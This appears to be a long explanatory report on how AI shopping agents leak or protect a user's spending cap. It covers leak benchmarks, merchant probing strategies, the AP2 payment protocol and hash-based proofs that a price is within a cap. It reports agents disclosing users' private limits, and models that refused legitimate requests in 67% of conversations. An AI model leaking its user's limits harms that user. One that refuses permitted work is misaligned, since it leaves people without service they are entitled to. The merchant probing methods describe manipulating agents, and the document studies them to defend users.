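Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude, the company's AI model, bought and sold things for 69 employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The Claude agents then bargained in a chat channel without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

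Some agents volunteered their spending limits when they could have made an offer without doing so. One that wanted a bike wrote in its first post that it had "up to $100" to spend. Another offered $3 for a bag of ping-pong balls and added that it could buy "one thing under $5".

The seller's agent asked for $75 for the bike, and the two agents settled on $65 rather than the buyer's limit. But the seller was a colleague with an old bike that needed repairs, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. These are also single examples, so they don't show how often agents disclose a limit.

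Many buyers in the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues also revealed their budgets when the seller asked. The researchers learned this by reading a sample of the conversations, so they too have no figure for how often buyers did this.

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) gave 13 models private facts and limits to protect while another party pressed for information. In one scenario, an agent is selling a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and the buyer asks for the lowest price. They ran each model through 36 scenarios under three sets of instructions and repeated the whole test five times.

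Nine models did fairly well overall, leaking a private fact in 12% of conversations and a private limit in 2%. When Li and Shi tested models from this group on 24 new scenarios, the rates rose to 18% and 9%. Not every scenario involves a price, so the leak rate is probably higher in those that do.

Three other models leaked very little, but they refused legitimate requests in 67% of conversations. A shopping agent like that might keep a $200 cap secret but also refuse to tell the shop the user's shoe size. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

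Agents can also partly reveal their budgets. In a sample dialogue from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer with a $56 budget offers $25 and says that this is "still under my budget", which tells the seller that the budget is above $25 but not by how much. *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of how well agents protect private information of all kinds, counts partial leaks separately from full ones. Without an explicit instruction to keep the information private, GPT-4 partly leaked 48.8% of it and fully leaked 11.0%.

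### Revealing a budget without stating it

An agent can reveal the most its user would pay even if nobody has told it the amount. *When Agents Shop for You* tested this with six fictional people who wanted headphones, from a graduate student to a serious audiophile. The researchers assigned each person a maximum price between $50 and $500 but gave the buying agent only a description of the person. The agent talked to a seller for up to four turns. Another copy of the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then read the conversation and estimated the buyer's maximum price.

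For comparison, the researchers gave other buying agents a budget and no description, and strictly instructed them to keep the number confidential. They ran 60 conversations for each amount in each condition, 720 in total.

| Actual amount | Average estimate when the agent had a description | Average estimate when the agent had a secret number |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
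| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

Each extra $1 of willingness to pay raised the estimate by $1.00 when the agent had a description and by only $0.21 when it had a secret number.

The agents revealed their budgets by how they shopped. The student's agent hesitated over paying $40 more for a better pair, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical details and did not object to a $400 price. When the researchers removed every mention of the person's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the budget estimates still rose by $0.93 for each extra $1 of budget.

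The same model played every role, and it may be unusually good at interpreting its own behaviour. The "actual" amounts for the described shoppers are also the researchers' judgements. They wrote three descriptions of people who would supposedly pay $300, but the average estimates were $290, $386 and $480.

The buying agents may have revealed the secret numbers less often in this experiment than they would in a real shop, because the seller had instructions not to ask about the budget unless the buyer brought it up. The experiment also tested descriptions and numbers separately, though a real user would often supply both.

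A merchant may find an estimate of the item's value to the user more useful than the spending cap, because a careful agent won't pay more than that value, even if the cap is higher.

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists four more clues to an agent's budget, all from how it bargains: how quickly it responds, the overall pattern of its offers, the size of its concessions, and how soon its offers settle. If an agent offers $100, then $140, then $155, then $160, the shrinking steps suggest that its limit is not far above $160.

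Search filters can reveal the cap more directly than conversation does. An agent that searches a shop's website for shoes "under $200" has given the shop the number. The leak experiments here use conversations, so they don't show how often agents reveal their caps this way.

### What sellers do with the number

In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some sellers raised their offers towards a budget the buyer had revealed. To measure how much knowing the budget is worth to a seller, researchers need to compare sellers that know it with sellers that don't.

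*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with ten recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A seller with a private cost bargained with a buyer with a private valuation, using 15 pairs of costs and valuations and letting each side start in turn. In one condition, the agents knew only whether a profitable deal was possible. In another, only the seller knew both figures, and in a third, both sides knew them.

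When the seller named a price and the buyer could only accept or refuse, sellers earned more if they knew the buyer's exact valuation. This was true of all ten models, whether or not the buyer also knew the seller's cost. GPT-5.1 sellers took 68.8% of the gains from the average deal when the agents knew only that a deal was possible, and 97.3% when both agents knew the buyer's valuation and the seller's cost. For shoes that cost the merchant $60 and are worth $150 to the user, those shares would mean prices of about $122 and $148.

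Most online shopping works this way, including purchases through AP2. However, the buyers in the experiment could not go to another shop, and the sellers learned each buyer's valuation rather than a spending cap. A seller can still use either in the same way against a satisficing agent.

The seller's advantage depended on making the offer. When the buyer named the price and the seller could only accept or refuse, sellers that alone knew both figures earned the same or less for nine of the ten models. With both sides fully informed, GPT-5.1 sellers kept 0.4% of the gains. Longer bargaining split the gains more evenly for many models but not all. With six messages and full information, Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% of the gains when they opened the bargaining.

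An agent can keep bargaining after it reveals its limit. In one conversation from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a GPT-5.2 seller told the buyer that the lowest price it could accept for some bananas was $1.20, and still sold them for $1.55. This is a single example and involves a seller's limit, but the buyer of the $65 bike also kept bargaining after saying that it had $100.

Sellers can also lose money by knowing more about buyers. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. When everyone knew everyone else's exact valuations and costs, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many profitable deals fell through. With Claude Opus 5.5 in every role, the agents achieved 64.1% of the possible gains, compared with 94.6% when they knew only how the buyers' valuations and the sellers' costs ranked. A merchant that discovers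 an agent's spending limit and prices just below it similarly risks losing the sale if the agent is also holding out for a better deal.

### Taking the first acceptable offer

Agents that keep their caps secret can still overpay if they stop looking too soon. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a simulated market built largely by Microsoft researchers. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid. The businesses' agents did not know the customers' budgets at the start.

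Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave a fast response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. This result doesn't measure how much the customers overpaid. But if agents treat price the same way, a shop that immediately offers shoes at $190 could win the sale from a slower shop that charges $120, even if neither shop knows the cap.

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the buyers with generous budgets who settled early had only one seller, so their mistake was to stop bargaining.

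Stronger models usually got better prices. Alongside its real market, Anthropic secretly ran versions in which it randomly gave some employees Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus buyers paid $2.45 less on average, in a market where the average price was about $20. The employees didn't notice the difference and rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair.

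Telling an agent to bargain hard helped the user less than giving them a better model. Employees who asked their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay significantly less.

The seller's model may affect the discount more than the buyer's does. Zhu and colleagues found that changing the seller's model shifted the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model shifted it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. If this also holds for newer models, a user may gain less by paying for a better agent than she would lose if the shop upgraded its own.

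### Telling the agent to keep quiet

The simplest defence is to instruct the buyer never to reveal its limit in messages that the seller can see. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, includes this rule. A strict instruction seems to have worked reasonably well in *When Agents Shop for You*, where a reader of the conversations could barely distinguish a $300 budget from a $500 one, but the sellers there did not press buyers for their budgets.

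Instructions helped less in *MAGPIE*, whose agents negotiated under more pressure. An explicit instruction to protect private information reduced the leak rate by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Li and Shi wrote a more detailed set of seven rules, based on more than 50 conversations in which an agent had failed its user. The rules held Claude Sonnet's overall failure rate to 19.4%. Li and Shi also trained smaller models to imitate a model following the rules. With both methods, agents that leaked less also refused more legitimate requests.

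### Keeping the cap away from the language model

A language model can't reveal a spending cap it was never given, and it doesn't need the cap because AP2's credential provider enforces it. A shopping agent could therefore keep the signed mandate in separate code and give the model only the product and a target price, such as $130. If the model found the product for $150, it would send that price to the code, which would return whether the purchase is allowed.

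The user would also have to enter the $200 limit outside her chat with the agent, such as in her banking app, and software other than the model would have to draft the mandate.

The case for this design is based on its structure rather than on a measured reduction in leaks. The model may waste time on shoes the user can't afford. It could also work out the cap by checking one price after another against the code, so the code would have to limit the number of checks. The merchant could also learn something from any refusal it sees.

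Separate code can also catch bad decisions. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the nine main models, agreed to pay more than its budget in over 10% of cases. Newer models make related mistakes. Erdogan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 agents that knew only their own side's figure tried to accept an offer worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations. A credential provider would not catch such a mistake if the price was within the cap, but code that also held the user's valuation could.

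In some of the negotiations in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), only the user could see the private valuation or cost, and the agent had to ask for guidance before making or accepting an offer. This would not suit someone who signs an open mandate so that she doesn't have to be present. When the buying agent worked alone, it received a valuation of 90 and a separate budget of 1,000. The valuation gives the agent a reason to refuse a price of 500, which the budget alone would not.

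Another option is to give the model the cap but check what it writes. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that software outside the model inspect each outgoing message for restricted information, including internal price limits, before the other company receives it. Such a filter could easily catch "$200" but would have more trouble catching a message that shows the user is in a hurry. The headphone experiment also suggests that removing telltale words is not enough.

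For that reason, *When Agents Shop for You* proposes changing what the agent knows or what the seller can observe. An intermediary could turn "a student who needs headphones for the library" into a general request for headphones with a long battery life. The agent could use a different persona in each session, or a service could combine requests from many buyers so sellers could not link a conversation to one person. The researchers have not tested these ideas, and they expect each to make the agent's choices less personal or less consistent.

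Both sides could also give their private figures to a neutral mediator. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models in a game where two agents exchanged goods. A third agent saw both sides' exact valuations and proposed a trade, which each side could privately accept or reject. The trades came close to the largest possible total gain. But the mediator's goal was to maximise that total, so a buyer could not rely on it to get her the lowest price.

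Finally, ordinary code could set the agent's opening offer. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), every buyer opened at 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever its budget, so that the seller could not identify the richest buyer from the first message. The researchers did this to make the task harder for a seller they were training, but a shopping agent could do the same. For shoes listed at $120, it would open at $30 to $36 whether the cap was $100 or $200. Its later offers could still reveal the cap if they depended on it.

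## How a merchant can infer a hidden cap from refusals

An agent that keeps its cap secret still has to answer each offer. If the agent buys at $150 but turns down $250, the merchant learns that the agent's acceptance threshold is at least $150 and below $250. Probing means making offers to learn the cap from the refusals.

A merchant that probes an agent with different prices measures the agent's threshold, the price above which it refuses. For a satisficing agent, which accepts any price within its cap, the threshold equals the cap. But if an agent with a $200 cap refuses $140 because a rival charges $130, its refusals reflect the rival's price and don't reveal the cap.

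### One purchase and a falling price

Suppose the merchant opens at $300 for a pair of shoes and lowers the price by $10 after each refusal. A satisficing agent with a $200 cap refuses ten offers, from $300 down to $210, and buys on the eleventh at $200. The merchant has charged the full cap without reading the mandate. On eBay, a seller who bids on his own item finds a bidder's maximum in a similar way, but by raising the price instead of lowering it.

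Smaller steps reveal the cap more exactly but take longer. An agent with a $205 cap would still pay $200 if the price fell in $10 steps. With $1 steps it would pay $205, on the 96th offer. The merchant has to work downwards because accepting an offer completes the sale. Once the agent has agreed to $150, the merchant can't try $175 for the same pair unless it finds an excuse to decline the payment and quote a new price.

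Several things can stop this:

- **Rivals.** If another shop charges $130 and the agent checks, it will refuse every price much above that.
- **Delay.** Two programs can get through eleven offers in seconds, but a merchant that changes its price once a day needs ten days. By then the mandate may have expired.
- **A limit on offers.** Suppose the agent considers only three offers from each shop. A merchant that wants to get from $300 to its ordinary $120 in equal steps has to offer $300, $210 and $120, and the agent pays $120. A merchant that happened to choose $200 as its second offer would still get the full cap.
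- **Refusing prices the agent would accept later.** An agent that can pay $200 may turn it down because it expects $190 next. If it holds out until $130, the merchant sees a threshold of $130.

### When one firm price earns more

Probing for a cap can be unprofitable for a merchant if buyers hold out for a lower price. In *Optimal Selling Strategies*, Riley and Zeckhauser (1983) compared haggling with a single take-it-or-leave-it price. Haggling lets a seller charge eager buyers more, but it also encourages buyers to refuse a high price in the hope of a lower one. They proved that the second effect is larger if the seller can commit to a strategy and buyers respond to it in their own best interest.

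In the earlier shoe shop example, the shoes cost the shop $60, and its shoppers' valuations are spread evenly from $60 to $180. The shop can hold its price at $120, or ask $130 and drop to $110 after a refusal.

| Merchant's strategy | What shoppers do | Profit per shopper |
|---|---|---|
| $120 only | Buy if the shoes are worth at least $120 | $30.00 |
| $130, then $110 | Take the first price below their valuation | $37.50 |
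| $130, then $110 | Wait for $110 | $29.17 |
| $130, then a 50% chance of $110 | Wait, unless the shoes are worth at least $150 | $25.83 |

The falling price beats the fixed one only in the second row, where shoppers don't look ahead. Satisficing agents behave this way, taking the first price they can accept. A merchant therefore has a reason to probe them with falling prices, but to keep its price fixed with agents that wait.

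Riley and Zeckhauser showed that a firm price remains best even if the seller sees only whether each buyer accepts or refuses, which is all a merchant learns from a silent agent. They assumed that buyers lose nothing by waiting for another offer, which is truer of software than of a person standing in a shop.

Their buyers are also indifferent to risk. In the last row of the table, a shopper who values the shoes at $145 can gain $15 for certain by paying $130, or wait for a 50% chance of gaining $35. Waiting is worth $17.50 on average, so she waits. A more cautious shopper would pay the $130. *Possibly Final Offers* shows that a seller can profit from making offers that may or may not be the last when buyers who value the item highly dislike risk. An agent told not to miss a limited edition would be such a buyer.

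A merchant may also try to get both benefits. Riley and Zeckhauser remark that a vendor who can get away with it should announce a fixed price and lower it only when it would otherwise lose the sale. They had found big-city hotel prices unexpectedly flexible. A merchant could post $120 to everyone and have its software quietly offer $110 to agents that decline to buy.

### Asking for a number after a refusal

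A seller can also learn a buyer's valuation after she has turned the price down. In a scheme that Riley and Zeckhauser describe, the seller invites the buyer to name her own price, *m*, and promises to accept it with a small probability proportional to *m*. If *v* is her valuation and *α* sets the size of the probability, her expected gain is

*αm*(*v* − *m*).

Suppose a shopper who values a pair of shoes at $110 has refused to pay $120. The merchant then lets her bid for a chance to buy them at the price she bids, with odds of one in 100,000 for each dollar. Her expected gain is highest when she bids half her valuation, or $55, so the merchant can double her bid to learn that the shoes are worth $110 to her. The merchant has a 0.055% chance of having to sell them for $55.

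Riley and Zeckhauser call the scheme mainly a theoretical nicety, because it costs the seller little for the same reason that it offers the buyer little. Many people would not bother to answer for an expected gain of three cents, but an agent might, since answering takes it almost no effort. If its user might shop there again, the agent should decline to answer or name a figure below her valuation, because the merchant could use her valuation to set the next price.

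### Waiting for a merchant that cannot hold firm

Many merchants can't commit to a single price. If a shopper refuses $120, the merchant can still make a profit by offering $100, and then $80 if the shopper refuses again. Shoppers who expect this have little reason to pay $120. According to the Coase conjecture, which the economist Ronald Coase put forward in 1972, a seller that can revise its price quickly and faces patient buyers will charge close to its costs almost immediately. For the shoes, that price would be little more than $60.

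Agents are well suited to waiting if their instructions allow it, but an instruction to buy as soon as the price falls below $100 rules it out. Waiting also works only if the shopper can do without the shoes for a while and the merchant doesn't run out.

*Managing Strategic Buyers* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2009) studies a seller that cannot commit to future prices but has to sell its stock before a deadline. With one item and only a few buyers, the seller asks prices that nobody will accept until the end, then drops sharply to a price still above cost. With many buyers, the seller lowers the price gradually, sorting the more eager buyers from the rest. An agent trying to buy the last concert ticket might therefore learn little from a week of high prices, because the seller makes its only serious offer on the final day.

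A merchant can sometimes commit by giving up the chance to learn. Zeithammer (2005), in *Optimal Selling in Dynamic Auctions*, describes this as a choice between adapting to what early prices reveal about demand and fixing all selling decisions at the start. One way to fix them is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls on a set schedule until somebody buys. *Essays on Dynamic Sales Mechanisms* finds that a seller that cannot commit may earn less than it would from a Dutch auction, even though the auction restricts the seller's choices.

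### Ten answers over repeated purchases

A merchant that sells to the same agent repeatedly can find the cap faster by binary search than by lowering the price step by step. It first quotes a price in the middle of the possible range, and each acceptance or refusal halves the range that remains. If the cap is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,024, ten answers are always enough to find it, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

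For a satisficing agent with a $200 cap, the search runs as follows.

| Offer | Answer | Caps still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $513 | Refuses | $1–$512 |
| $257 | Refuses | $1–$256 |
| $129 | Buys | $129–$256 |
| $193 | Buys | $193–$256 |
| $225 | Refuses | $193–$224 |
| $209 | Refuses | $193–$208 |
| $201 | Refuses | $193–$200 |
| $197 | Buys | $197–$200 |
| $199 | Buys | $199–$200 |
| $200 | Buys | $200 |

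Five of the answers are purchases, so a merchant that can make a new offer straight after each refusal knows the exact cap by the fifth order. If an agent buys contact lenses every month, the merchant would learn the cap in less than half a year. The agent would be paying $193 by the second order, $7 below its cap.

Binary search requires few test prices, but each refusal may send the agent to another shop. A merchant that already sells reliably at $129 might prefer to raise its price by a few dollars a month and stop at the first refusal.

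The method also relies on the cap staying the same and on the agent answering consistently. If the user signs a new mandate halfway through, or the agent's answers are partly random, the merchant may discard the half of the range that contains the cap.

### Learning the typical cap from many buyers

A merchant can also learn from shoppers it will never see again. Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton studied this in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*, which began the study of how sellers learn from posted prices, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*. In their model, the seller has an unlimited supply of an item, such as a song, and each buyer wants at most one copy.

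Their measure of success is regret, which is the revenue a seller loses by having to learn. It compares the seller's revenue with what it would have earned by charging the best single price from the start. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) restates their bounds for *T* buyers whose valuations come at random from one unknown distribution between 0 and 1:

- No pricing method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than √*T*.
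- One method keeps regret to about *C*√(*T* log *T*), where *C* depends on the distribution.

Suppose the highest valuation is $200 and, ignoring constants, the merchant's regret after *T* buyers is √*T* times that amount. After 100 buyers, the merchant has lost 10 × $200 = $2,000, or $20 per buyer. After 10,000 buyers, it has lost 100 × $200 = $20,000, or $2 per buyer. Learning therefore costs a large shop less per buyer than a small one.

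These bounds describe how quickly a merchant can find a profitable price to charge a whole population, not how quickly it can find one user's cap. They require the distribution of buyers' valuations to stay the same, and the second bound also requires certain conditions on the demand curve, which gives the share of buyers who would pay each price. They also assume that each buyer answers honestly, accepting any price below her valuation. This is reasonable for someone who buys once, because her refusal can lower the price only for other people.

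The assumption is less safe if one shopping app buys for a million users. The app could have its agents refuse to pay $200 for a while to bring the price down for everybody. But the users who went without shoes at first would not necessarily be the ones who later got the lower price.

### Refusing now to pay less later

A buyer who expects to return may refuse a price she would otherwise accept, to hide how much she can pay. If she pays a high price once, the merchant learns that she can and may charge it from then on. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

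*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) shows how badly strategic refusals can hurt a seller. Its setting is online advertising, where the same company may buy thousands of slots a day and is often the only bidder. Suppose the buyer accepts only prices below a very small amount. An ordinary learning algorithm will learn that higher prices earn nothing and will soon offer a price below that amount almost every time. Its regret is low by the usual measure, because no higher price would have sold anything to a buyer who behaved this way.

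Amin and colleagues define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. They also propose a simple pricing rule for a buyer with a fixed valuation. The seller starts with a high price, multiplies it by a fixed fraction after each refusal, and keeps it unchanged after each purchase. For 100 rounds, they recommend a fraction of 10/11.

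Suppose an agent can buy one article a day from an online archive for 100 days. Each article is worth $2 to the agent's user and costs the archive nothing to supply. The price starts at $3. The results below come from applying the rule to this example.

| How the agent behaves | Refusals | Price from then on | User's total gain | Archive's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at any price below $2 | 5 | $1.86 | $13 | $177 |
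| Looks ahead, but values each day's gain 20% less than the day before's | 8 | $1.40 | $55 | $129 |
| Looks ahead and is fully patient | 26 | $0.25 | $129 | $19 |

The patient agent gives up 26 articles and pays 25 cents for each of the other 74. A merchant watching the agent's refusals would never learn that the agent could pay $2.

The second row shows why the buyer's impatience protects the seller. Amin and colleagues measure patience by the buyer's horizon, which is the sum of the weights the buyer gives to all rounds. The horizon is about 5 days with the 20% discount, compared with 100 for the patient agent. They prove that, for any pricing rule, strategic regret grows at least in proportion to this horizon. Against a fully patient buyer, the seller's losses therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

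They also give a rule for valuations that vary from round to round. The seller divides time into phases, each twice as long as the last. It tests every price on its list for a set number of rounds and then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. A buyer can lie during the tests to get a better price afterwards, but longer tests discourage this because she has to give up more purchases.

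Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces its pricing rule, which a shop is unlikely to do. Some users also can't skip purchases. Someone who needs contact lenses can't go without them for 26 months, although her agent could refuse several offers on the same day if the merchant kept making them. Amin and colleagues cite some evidence of strategic buying in real markets, from a study which found that it reduced the seller's revenue in search advertising auctions.

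Later work examines the problem from the buyer's side. Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet (2020), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, survey ways buyers can manipulate a seller that learns from their bids, for example to lower its minimum price. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) presents bidding strategies that a buyer can adapt to her knowledge of the auction and use to calculate the cost of revealing her valuation.

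A merchant can also manipulate an agent that learns from its past purchases what counts as a good price. The merchant could keep its price high for a month so that $180 then looks like a bargain. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) addresses a related risk by presenting learning methods for bidders who face a strategic auctioneer. An agent that also collects prices from other shops would be harder to mislead.

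### What the payment protocol adds

A merchant can't tell from a refusal alone why an agent declined to buy. The agent may have reached its cap, found a better price or lost its internet connection. Payment protocols create further signals that can help the merchant distinguish these causes. When the user is absent from a purchase, AP2 distributes these signals as follows.

| Signal | Who receives it in AP2 |
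|---|---|
| Error from the credential provider's check | The shopping agent |
| Error from the merchant payment processor | The shopping agent, the credential provider and possibly the network; the merchant also sees it if it is its own processor |
| Missing payment token | The shopping agent knows that it has no token; the merchant sees only an unfinished order |
| Request for the user's approval | The agent, from whichever company returned the error; the merchant can see afterwards that the user approved the order |
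| Edits to the order | The agent and the merchant, which signs each new checkout |
| Response time | Any company can time the messages it exchanges with the agent |
| Remaining budget | The agent and the credential provider; the merchant can add up only its own sales |

When a price exceeds the cap, the merchant normally sees only an unfinished checkout, because under AP2 the agent goes to the credential provider first.

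AP2 defines four general error codes, none specific to a price above the cap. The closest is `invalid_mandate`, for a mandate that does not approve the requested action. However, an error receipt can also contain a plain-language description. If the credential provider's software wrote "exceeds the $200 limit" there, the agent's language model might read the number and repeat it to the merchant, even if the developers had kept the mandate itself from the model.

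UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* lists seven more codes, for problems such as an expired mandate or an invalid signature. None indicates that a price was above the cap. But under UCP, the Payment Mandate passes through the merchant on its way to the processor. If the processor rejected an over-limit payment, the merchant would learn that the payment had failed after the agent agreed to the price. That reveals more than an ordinary refusal, because the agent was evidently willing to pay. The credential provider's earlier check should normally stop such a payment before it reaches the processor.

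Suppose an agent has bought contact lenses at $50, $60 and $70 without the user present. The merchant then raises the price to $85. The order stops for three hours, then arrives with a mandate the user has approved directly instead of the usual open mandate and agent's signature. The merchant can infer that $85 was probably above the cap, and that the user will pay it anyway.

A merchant can estimate an agent's threshold from changes to its order. The mandate fixes the quantities, but the agent may be able to choose cheaper delivery or another acceptable colour. If the agent sees a $210 total, switches from express to standard delivery and then buys at $195, its threshold probably lies between those two figures.

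If code rejects any price above the cap in a fraction of a second, while the language model takes several seconds to evaluate a price below it, the merchant can tell from the response time alone whether its price is above the cap. The agent can prevent this by taking the same total time to answer every offer.

Suppose a user has signed a mandate with a total budget of $700 for contact lenses, and the agent has spent $640 on eight orders at $80 each. The agent refuses a ninth order at $80 but accepts when the merchant offers $60. If this merchant made all the sales under the mandate, it can work out that the budget is at least $700 and less than $720. A budget that covers several shops is harder to infer because each shop sees only part of the spending.

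### Merchants that pool what they learn

Merchants can learn faster by pooling the answers they get from buyers. If 100 small shops with 100 buyers each sold the same item to similar customers and shared their answers, they could learn roughly as fast as one shop with 10,000 buyers.

A payment processor shared by many merchants is the obvious party to infer a cap from refusals. AP2 lets merchants have a technology provider, which may be the processor, check Checkout Mandates for them. That provider could see the items, prices and failed payments at every shop it serves. It wouldn't automatically see quotes that agents turned down before paying, unless it also ran the shops' checkout software.

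Pooled refusals can raise prices as well as lower them. In an example adapted from Riley and Zeckhauser, a seller with a single item thinks there is a 90% chance that every shopper would pay $100, and a 10% chance that nine shoppers in ten would pay $200 and the rest only $20. If attracting shoppers is expensive, the seller's best opening price is just under $100. A refusal rules out the first possibility, so the seller asks the next shopper for almost $200.

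To combine answers about one user, the shops need a way to recognise her agent. They can use the agent's public key, which is in the open Checkout Mandate and stays the same wherever the agent presents the mandate. The merchant also passes a hash of this mandate to the processor with each payment, as AP2's example flow shows. Selective disclosure can hide a rival shop's name, but it doesn't change the key.

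An agent that turns down a quote has not yet sent the merchant this mandate, so the key links purchases and failed payments more easily than it links refusals. Two shops are most likely to hold the same mandate if the first payment failed or the mandate allows repeat purchases.

Shops may recognise the user more simply, such as by her delivery address. Suppose an agent buying for one address has refused $260, $230 and $210 for the same shoes at three shops. A fourth shop that knows this can open at $200 instead of $300. It may be wrong about the cap, since an agent comparing shops would refuse all three prices if it had already seen the shoes for $130.

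An agent would be harder to follow from one task to the next if it used a new key for each mandate. It could also ask for a price using only the buyer's region, and supply her street address once it has decided to buy. UCP recommends that early information about a buyer should not identify her, and allows the agent to give more detail as the purchase proceeds. Once the merchant has the full address, it might have to correct the tax or delivery charge, which would give it another chance to change the total.

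## Proving that a price is within the cap without revealing the cap

A credential provider can approve a $199 payment under a $200 cap knowing only that the price is no higher than the cap, but AP2 gives it the cap itself. Selective disclosure can't solve this problem because it can only reveal the exact cap or hide it completely. The problem matters most when the merchant is also the payment processor or the credential provider.

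Five designs would let a company confirm that a price is allowed while learning less about the cap. The simplest relies on the credential provider to keep the cap secret, and the most complex hides it from every company that checks the payment. None of them helps a user whose shopping agent comes from the merchant, because that agent already knows the cap.

### A token for the exact price

The credential provider can check the cap and then issue a token that contains only the price. For the $199 shoes, this would work as follows:

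1. The merchant signs a checkout for $199.
2. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider and to nobody else.
3. The credential provider confirms that 19,900 cents is within the 20,000 allowed. It creates a token that works once, for $199 and for this checkout.
4. The merchant forwards the token to its processor, which confirms the amount and the checkout.

Hiding the cap adds negligible overhead. In AP2, the credential provider already checks the mandate before it releases a token, so the main change is to leave the open mandate out of the token.

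In return, the processor has to trust the credential provider. AP2's security rules require both companies to verify the user's signature on the Payment Mandate. When the user is absent, her signature is on the open mandate, which contains the cap. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, also requires each company to make its own checks instead of relying solely on another's word. An attacker who took over the credential provider could issue a token for $500 against a $200 cap, and a processor that saw only the token would accept it.

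An exact-price token is a good choice when the credential provider is independent and well run, but it does nothing to hide the cap from a merchant that is its own credential provider.

### Signed statements that the cap is "at least" an amount

The trusted surface could replace the cap with a list of true statements about it. For a $200 cap, it would sign "the cap is at least $10", "at least $20" and so on up to "at least $200", and hide each statement behind its own salted hash. The agent reveals only the statement with the lowest amount that covers the price. For a bill of $141.60 it reveals "at least $150", and for the $199 shoes it reveals "at least $200".

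This needs no new cryptography. AP2 already hides the items in a list of allowed merchants in the same way, and it lets developers define new types of constraint. But every company that checks the mandate would have to support the new type, because AP2 requires them to reject any constraint they don't recognise.

If the list contained only hashes of true statements, their number would reveal the cap, since 20 hashes in steps of $10 mean a cap of $200. The trusted surface can prevent this by adding decoy hashes until every list has the same length, such as 100. It also has to shuffle the list, or a merchant that saw the agent reveal the twentieth hash, and later the twenty-fifth, could work out how the list was arranged.

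Smaller steps match the user's cap more closely but make the list longer. With $10 steps, a user who wants a cap of $205 can't buy a $203 item, because the most she can truthfully state is that her cap is at least $200. One-cent steps would solve this, but a list covering every amount up to $1,000 would need 100,000 hashes. At 43 characters each, that is about 4.3 million characters, compared with 4,300 for the list of 100.

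Ordinary code, rather than a language model, should choose which statement to reveal. If the cap were $200, a model that sent "at least $200" to support a $120 purchase would reveal the full cap unnecessarily.

### Counting with hashes

A chain of hashes can replace the long list. Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir used this idea in PayWord, a scheme for very small payments. *HashWires* (Chalkias, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes how to adapt it to prove that a hidden number reaches a threshold.

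Suppose the trusted surface picks a random seed and hashes it 20,000 times, once for each cent of the $200 cap. It signs only the final result and gives the agent the seed. To show that the cap covers $199, the agent hashes the seed 100 times and sends what it gets. The recipient hashes this another 19,900 times and arrives at the signed result. In symbols, if *H* is the hash function, *r* the seed, *k* the cap and *t* the price, the agent sends *H*^(*k*−*t*)(*r*), and the recipient checks that

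*H*^*t*(*H*^(*k*−*t*)(*r*)) = *H*^*k*(*r*).

The recipient counts only its own 19,900 steps. It can't tell whether the agent took 100 steps before that or 30,000, so it doesn't learn the cap.

For a price of $201, the agent would need a value 100 steps before the seed. Hashes are easy to calculate forwards but infeasible to reverse, so an agent that received an honestly chosen seed can't calculate that value. But an agent that built the chain itself could have started 100 steps earlier and kept the value, so the method requires a trusted party to create the chain. In AP2, that would be the trusted surface.

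PayWord becomes slow for large numbers because the work grows with the number. HashWires splits the number into digits and gives each digit a short chain. In base ten, a cap of 20,000 needs chains for two numbers, 20,000 and 19,999. Every price below 20,000 has digits no larger than the matching digits of 19,999. For a price of 19,900, the recipient takes 1 + 9 + 9 + 0 + 0 = 19 steps along the chains instead of 19,900. The full scheme also hides which of the two numbers the agent used, since that could reveal something about the cap.

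A HashWires proof takes 177 bytes with chains of 2,048 steps and numbers up to 2³², which is about $43 million if the numbers are in cents. Chalkias and colleagues also fixed a weakness in PayWord that lets anyone who receives a proof for $199 hash it further to make a proof for a lower amount.

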